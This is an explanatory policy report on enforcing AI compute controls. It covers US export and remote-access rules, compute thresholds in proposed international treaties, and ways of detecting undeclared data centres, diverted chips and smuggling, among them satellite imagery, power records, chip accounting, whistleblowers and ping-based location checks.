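# Enforcing compute controls across jurisdictions: detection, verification and proportionality

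## What compute controls are and what counts as breaking them

Compute controls are legal rules that restrict the possession, location or use of large amounts of computing power, or require it to be licensed or reported. Compute means the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models, and in practice it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. The European Union and California attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would ban training above some limit.

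Chips are easier to regulate than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI development also needs, mostly because they are physical objects. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains why this matters. Frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of today's) need huge numbers of chips, and training compute has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Clusters that large fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can notice them. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas data and code can be copied freely once released. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

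The supply of advanced chips also depends on very few firms. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the whole process requires. A government with influence over these few companies can therefore affect the global supply.

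Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector who could prove that a model's training took fewer than a given number of operations would still need a separate argument that this was the right limit. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold to catch models with the same capability.

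### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because data centres hold many types of chips, analysts express their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or about one kilowatt each.

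At 40 per cent of its peak speed, which is fairly ordinary for large training runs, such a cluster would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. It would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and a cluster ten times the size would need nine or ten months. A limit on FLOP therefore covers different cases from a limit on chips, because a small cluster will exceed the FLOP limit if it runs for long enough and a huge cluster never will if nobody uses it for training.

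### Controls in force and caps on paper

US export controls are the strongest compute controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations and buyers. Sales to China need one, and so do sales to companies elsewhere with a headquarters or parent company there. A much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide and set allocations by country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also extended its controls to rented computing power.

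Reporting duties, by contrast, set no upper limit on compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in a stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper surveys the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the survey are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

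International caps exist only as proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the thresholds in four of them: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Above the lower thresholds in the table, Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence.

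| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training monitored or licensed above | Hardware forbidden above | Hardware monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

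Some of these thresholds measure hardware, such as 16 H100s, and others measure computation, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, so they do not form a single scale. The ceilings on training differ by a factor of a thousand. Hardware comes under supervision at 16 H100s for Scher and colleagues, about 100 for Miotti and colleagues and about 1,000 for Aguirre, converting at the H100's peak speed. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers. Running at 40 per cent of peak, they would take eighteen days to pass 10²² FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would start monitoring a run, and about five years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. The hardware and monitoring thresholds in that proposal are therefore roughly consistent with each other.

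The same compute threshold can also have very different consequences. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer in Europe takes on paperwork and safety duties, but under the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues it would have to stop. Every model that counts as "frontier" in California would be illegal under that proposal and the one by Scher and colleagues, whereas the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would license such models up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

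Low thresholds are the hardest to enforce. Baker and colleagues' catalogue of verification methods is among the most detailed available, but it covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, far above a 16-chip threshold. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips into monitored facilities, which would reduce the number of places to watch but would not address chips that owners keep out of those facilities.

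### Four breaches

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user it was not authorised for. To prove it, an investigator has to show that the chip's location or holder differs from the one listed in its papers, regardless of what the chip has been computing.

An undeclared facility is a data centre above the threshold that its operator has hidden from the authority entitled to know of it. An investigator must establish both that the building holds enough chips to meet the threshold and that the operator failed to make a required declaration. A large data centre that appears in no public database breaks no rule in a country that does not require a declaration. Such duties may be coming. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access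 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The breach in an unreported or forbidden training run is the computation itself, and every chip may be where it should be, in a known facility. Chip counts and power records put an upper bound on how much work a cluster could have done in a month, but the cluster might have spent that month answering users' questions rather than training a model. Evidence of this breach has to show how many operations went into training and, where the rule is a reporting duty, that the developer failed to report them. The run can also be spread across several sites. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralised collections of chips among the things a verifier would need to rule out.

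Remote access means that a customer in one country uses chips that stay in another. Where a rule forbids this for certain customers, the relevant evidence is who rented the capacity, who ultimately owns the renter, and how much capacity the renter received.

### Rented chips in Malaysia

If a Malaysian data centre acquired 2,000 H100s with the required paperwork and now rents 800 of them to a company that has a parent in Beijing and could not lawfully have bought them, has anyone broken a control?

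The chips have not been diverted, because they are at the location and with the owner that the exporter declared. The facility is not secret. The customer may be training a very large model, but no international cap on training is in force. Only the remote access could be a violation, depending on the date and the quantities.

Until late 2026, the rules on renting advanced chips remotely were unclear. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes Chinese companies as unable to buy the most advanced chips but apparently able to rent time on them abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025 the agency warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence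 or weapons use, but it did not ban the practice.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence where a data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. The 800 rented chips exceed that threshold, so the arrangement is now a breach unless it is licensed. An arrangement can also become a breach long after the chips are delivered, because the rule covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

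A smaller tenancy, of 600 chips in a 1,000-chip data centre, would fall below the new threshold. But BIS maintains that an older control, on exports "for an entity" based in China, always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the agency is advising companies that read the older control more narrowly to disclose their violations. On BIS's reading, the smaller tenancy may also be a breach, possibly one that predates the new threshold.

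Tools for catching diversion would help little in either version. A visiting official would find every chip in its rack, and a location check would correctly place the chips in Malaysia. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says more generally that developers can get around verification based on geolocation or shipment tracing by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. An investigator would need the rental contracts, the customer's ownership records and a log of how much capacity the customer received.

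Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. The same article reports a claim by a former OpenAI researcher that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. If the claim is true, it is evidence that barred customers got hold of the compute, but they could have used smuggled chips at home or rented ones abroad. An enforcer would have to find out which before deciding whom, if anyone, to penalise.

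### Detection, verification and response

Detection means finding a sign that a breach may have occurred. Verification means checking, to a stated level of confidence, whether a party is complying. Response is what a government or company then does, such as imposing a fine or cutting off supply.

Remote access and chip diversion overlap in practice. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Commerce agents and Singapore police carried out on-site checks and interviews, and the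 Justice Department later took over the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Nvidia therefore acted well before the authorities had finished verifying anything, while Commerce had been criticised for not placing Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

Verification may also be inconclusive because the suspected party refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a procedural violation in itself, or presume from it that a substantive violation has occurred, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

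Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an international agreement must control any computing capacity large enough to break it. Enforcers then have to keep the chips in monitored facilities compliant, track new chips from the factory into such facilities, and find existing chips that someone has hidden. If tracking worked perfectly, enforcers would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began, because no new chips could be diverted afterwards. If the search fails, inspectors see only the compute that its owners choose to show them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first task to fail as thresholds fall, since a small data centre looks much like any other building. They leave open how to respond to a detected violation.

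Three of the four breaches fit this division. A diverted chip is a failure of tracking, an undeclared facility is a failure of the search, and a forbidden run on a known cluster is a failure of monitoring. Remote access fits less well, because a customer can rent compute without acquiring a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten classify restrictions on cloud access for countries outside an agreement as control of new supply, but identity checks by compute providers as monitoring of known facilities. Of the eight proposals they compare, only Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes the cloud restrictions, and only the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues include the identity checks.

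## Finding undeclared data centres

To find undeclared data centres, an authority has to compile its own list of large sites and compare it with operators' declarations. Public lists are incomplete even for commercial data centres that no one is trying to hide. Investigators can use a building's appearance, heat and electricity use, its permits and purchase records, sales records for its chips, and information from people who know about it. Most of this evidence is weaker for smaller facilities.

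### Cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power use. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what this equipment would look like for data centres of several sizes.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Its operator would normally remove this with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building could be as small as 2,000 square metres, and such large cooling equipment would make it conspicuous. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled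 chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence that satellite detection works in practice is a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show that the classifier always misses small facilities, since a method that could find half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results do not show where in that range detection starts to fail.

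Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger facilities the sample contained. If there were thirty, for example, detecting all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about one in ten. They also do not report a false alarm rate, so an authority cannot tell how many hospitals and factories the classifier would flag for each real data centre.

Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. But these pictures still show only a building's exterior, and a state that wants to hide a data centre can close its airspace to these flights.

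As chips become more efficient, the same computing power also needs less cooling equipment. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its catalogue of large sites, the non-profit research institute Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this Nebraska data centre had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. By the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than half the power and cooling it needs today. Any minimum detectable size measured in H100-equivalents will therefore rise, even if satellites continue to find the same buildings.

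### Heat and electricity

Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because the chips inside run constantly. The heat is visible in some cases; an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, had created a heat island around it.

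SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt hall at an American site. All the rooftop cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so the hall was not yet running, although its reported start date was October 2025. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and was describing its own work, but the example shows how thermal images can add to ordinary photographs, which would have shown an apparently finished data centre. Neither kind of image shows what the computers are doing, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other.

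Electricity records offer a separate check, because a data centre's demand is high and nearly flat, whereas most commercial buildings use more power by day than at night. But many other customers also have flat demand, including cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. The table sets out their comparisons.

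| Facility size | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Other buildings with similar cooling | Other customers with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly much larger buildings | smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
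| 100 H100-equivalents | about 100 kW | packaged air conditioners | nearly half of US commercial buildings | millions of mid-sized businesses |

Electricity records are most useful in combination with images because the two methods fail for different reasons. A data centre that looks like a warehouse may still have an electricity bill far too high for one. But investigators need the utility's cooperation to see the bill, and there is no bill if the operator generates its own power.

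Other physical traces are less useful in a search. A training run's heavy data traffic stays inside the facility, where outsiders cannot intercept it. Sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion.

### Permits, purchases and public catalogues

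Building a data centre also creates records, because developers need building permits and grid connections and buy specialised equipment besides chips. Epoch AI builds its catalogue mainly from satellite images, permitting documents and company statements. For the Omaha site, it estimated the power supply partly from the cooling equipment, then used chip availability and efficiency to estimate the computing capacity. It lists Google as the owner of the chips but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

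Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue hold 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. This is a poor measure of how many data centres anyone could find, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites and relies on public sources. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI explains that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. A hundred megawatts supports roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public catalogues are therefore likely to miss many facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, even though their owners have not tried to hide them.

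A government could do better with access to suppliers' private records. Baker and colleagues list these records and financial audits among the supplements to stronger forms of verification. They note that an organisation can forge its accounts, but its staff would have to keep quiet. Intelligence services can also trace spending from outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching for purchases of chips and other data-centre components, since a secret AI project would be very expensive.

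### Accounting for chips

An authority can count chips instead of looking for buildings. It subtracts the chips it can locate from the number that manufacturers have sold, and the remainder limits how much computing power undeclared data centres could have.

The best public attempt at the first half of this sum is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It estimates sales mainly from chip companies' revenue, then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to give a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world total. The total has grown rapidly from the little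 more than 15 million given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, in data that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026.

In the data, 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million are attributed to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

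The bound is very loose. A single cluster of a million H100-equivalents would draw roughly a gigawatt and be extremely hard to conceal, but the same computing capacity could be split into ten clusters of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000. The estimates are also too uncertain to support a remainder of only a million. For Google's TPUs alone, Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is wider than the entire remainder.

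More importantly, a chip's owner may be known when its location is not. If the located facilities hold 15 per cent of the total, they account for about 3 million H100-equivalents. That leaves some 17 million in places the catalogue does not cover, of which more than 12 million have a known owner. Nearly all of these are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres. But if a well-known company kept an undeclared site on behalf of its government, the chips there would count as traced, so the million is a limit only on what unknown owners could be hiding.

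Epoch AI's figures have other gaps. The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips, and the totals leave out unsold stock. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later. Governments could close some of these gaps by requiring records from manufacturers and buyers, which Epoch AI cannot do. They would also have to keep improving the records as production grows, because an error of 5 per cent is about a million in a stock of 20 million and would be two million if the stock doubled.

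### Clusters that someone is hiding

Everything so far assumes that the operator is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. Clusters in this range could break most of the proposed international limits. Even the smallest would exceed the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about three days.

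Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellite detection comes from a single piece of open research, Clymer's. That research shows that satellites can detect a data centre of that size, but not that they would miss a smaller one, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. The two also say that they have not investigated concealment in much depth and that its possibilities are very uncertain. Their conclusion rests on reasoning about which traces an operator could suppress, not on a trial in which one team hid a cluster and another looked for it.

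A data centre that is hidden once finished may still be noticed while it is being built. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that even a data centre on the seabed would be easiest to notice during construction. Baker and colleagues argue that each unusual step taken to avoid satellite detection, such as building underground, tends to add costs and involve more accomplices, any of whom might reveal the project.

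### Insiders and intelligence services

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a determined state could evade them. They put much more weight on people. Their scheme has whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. Frontier AI has involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

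A whistleblower programme could let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, so that they could recognise false statements. Regular in-person meetings with verifiers would make it harder for the employer to silence them. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Verifiers could also interview employees in the hope of accidental disclosures, for example when colleagues who have agreed on a false story contradict each other.

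Insiders have been important in other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that more than 90 per cent of the whistleblowers in its sample worked inside the organisation they reported, and that about 80 per cent of those were mid-level employees or executives. But the sample came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it cannot show how often a secret survives because nobody comes forward. Staff who report a secret military site would also face much greater risks than employees who report fraud to a financial regulator.

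Verifiers can arrange regular meetings only with staff they know about, and an undeclared data centre has no declared staff. The programme would therefore have to reach people on the edges of the project, such as engineers who moved there from a known company, or contractors and suppliers.

Intelligence services can look for undeclared data centres without the suspected state's cooperation, and there is a strong precedent for relying on them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that tips from national agencies have played a primary role in prompting International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigations of undeclared nuclear facilities, and appear to be irreplaceable. Countries with weak intelligence services could also benefit, as Baker and colleagues suggest that in an agreement including the United States and China, other members might trust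 each of the two to watch the other. The nuclear comparison has limits, however. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI research seems harder to detect than its historical analogues because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective" at exposing a large hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and call the effectiveness of all three layers unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty, and a careful state could restrict the project to a small group of vetted people under surveillance. That group may shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

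These positions are closer to Koopmanschap and Barten's than they first appear. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend whistleblower programmes, and say only that the search cannot give full confidence. Baker and colleagues describe how a hidden cluster might come to light, but do not estimate how often one would. The evidence supports using insiders and intelligence to look for hidden clusters, but not treating the absence of a tip as proof that there are none, especially for a cluster near 10,000 H100-equivalents that a small and loyal team could run.

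Scher and Thiergart also do not rely on the search. They recommend tracking the chips themselves, because they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. Such a cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centres have enough power to house one. Fewer than twenty factories make advanced AI chips, while most data centres contain none of these chips, so inspectors who started from buildings would waste much of their effort and might have to ask for access to sensitive government sites. This argument is sound for future production but weaker for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold, because inspectors would have to find out where that hardware is and who owns it.

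### Training across many small sites

Searching for large buildings makes sense only if large training runs need them. At present, developers usually train a model in one data centre or a few, because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Researchers are reducing that need through distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places each work on part of the training data and share results less often. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip run split among twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. They argue that a state that wanted to evade an agreement could easily afford this, even if it cost 30 per cent more.

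The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) faces a more extreme version of this problem. It requires owners to register clusters above a 16-H100 threshold, and it counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other, or work together over a network. The draft therefore already forbids distributed training on unregistered chips. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could assemble thousands of chips in small groups that each stay below the threshold. An inspector who found one group would see nothing that needed registration, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

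In April 2026 MIRI responded by adding a memory limit. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because a site that takes part in training has to hold the model, or its share of it, in its chips' memory. Under the old definition, a site could have modest computing speed but a lot of memory, and so contribute more to a secret run than the drafters intended. The new limit reduces the number of chips each unregistered site can have.

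MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because both numbers come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs than anyone has attempted. MIRI also announced the numbers before publishing the full research.

A lower threshold makes a hidden operation larger and more awkward to run, though each site is no easier to detect. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as eighteen American homes, far too little for any of the physical methods, so detection at this level depends almost entirely on chip records and on people. MIRI expects that the operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would eventually report it or leave evidence for a foreign intelligence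 service. Its argument also relies on authorities having located nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, and on inspections that might link one site to the others.

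## Finding chips that have left their permitted location

Chip records help an authority only if they show where each chip is now, and many stop at an early sale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the usual path. A US company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a factory abroad makes it. The chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. Chips can be diverted at each sale, and American investigators have trouble noticing or stopping this because production takes place abroad.

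### Where chips leave the supply chain

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers two smuggling routes to China the most likely. According to its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), some smugglers use shell companies in third countries to buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. Others set up a working cloud company in a third country, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip companies, and re-export some of them. The cloud company is probably harder to identify from its paperwork because it has a real business, and an investigator would have to count its chips to find that some were missing.

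In the largest smuggling indictment up to April 2026, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed servers on to China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

Public documents show very little of this trade. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold to China* summarises a report by the non-profit C4ADS, which found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips as part of larger equipment contracts. C4ADS could trace only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, to such purchases between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These sums are far smaller than those in the Supermicro allegation, partly because C4ADS counted only chips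 that the documents explicitly mentioned.

BIS's other sources, according to Feldgoise, include trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that the goods are there. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can show where a suspicious shipment went but not how many unsuspected shipments took the same route.

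### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulated two smuggling routes many times, with different values each time for uncertain quantities such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. As a rough check, it also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' stock claims implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

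Epoch AI made a later estimate with two separate models. One starts from alleged diversions outside China, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The result has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

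The other model starts from the grey market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. After an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, the median is 700,000 H100-equivalents and the range is 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two models into a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

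The table compares these results with the earlier estimates, using the figures Epoch AI gives for all three. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and research outlet, took the CNAS estimate for 2024 and projected it forward. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
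| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024 and 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI's grey-market model also relies heavily on CNAS. The lower end of Epoch AI's combined range, 290,000, also calls for some caution. It is higher than the lower end of either model alone because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, which narrows the range. Anyone who trusts only one of the models should use that model's wider range.

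The greatest uncertainty is what share of smuggling investigators and journalists have detected. If they had correctly identified 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. The rate cannot be calculated from the known cases alone, because they exclude undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes a median rate of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

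The known cases are also few. Two of them, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversions. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published the list, and Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of Megaspeed's apparently missing chips went to China.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may also appear in the alleged cases. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the lowest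 estimates from CNAS.

Even 290,000 H100-equivalents could fill 29 clusters of 10,000, the smallest size that satellite searches have reliably found. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification would let an enforcer check where a chip is after its sale. The time the chip takes to answer a message puts an upper limit on its distance from the sender.

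The manufacturer stores a secret digital key inside the chip. Later, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. The reply can't be prepared in advance because nobody can predict the number, and only a device that holds the chip's key can produce a valid signature.

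Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. As the signal has to go out and back, each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server, and a chip 2,000 kilometres away cannot reply in under 20 milliseconds. (These limits assume that the signal travels by fibre; radio signals are about half as fast again.)

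Real networks are slower than this. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. These delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. If several servers send challenges, each response gives a maximum distance from that server, and the chip must be in the area where those ranges overlap.

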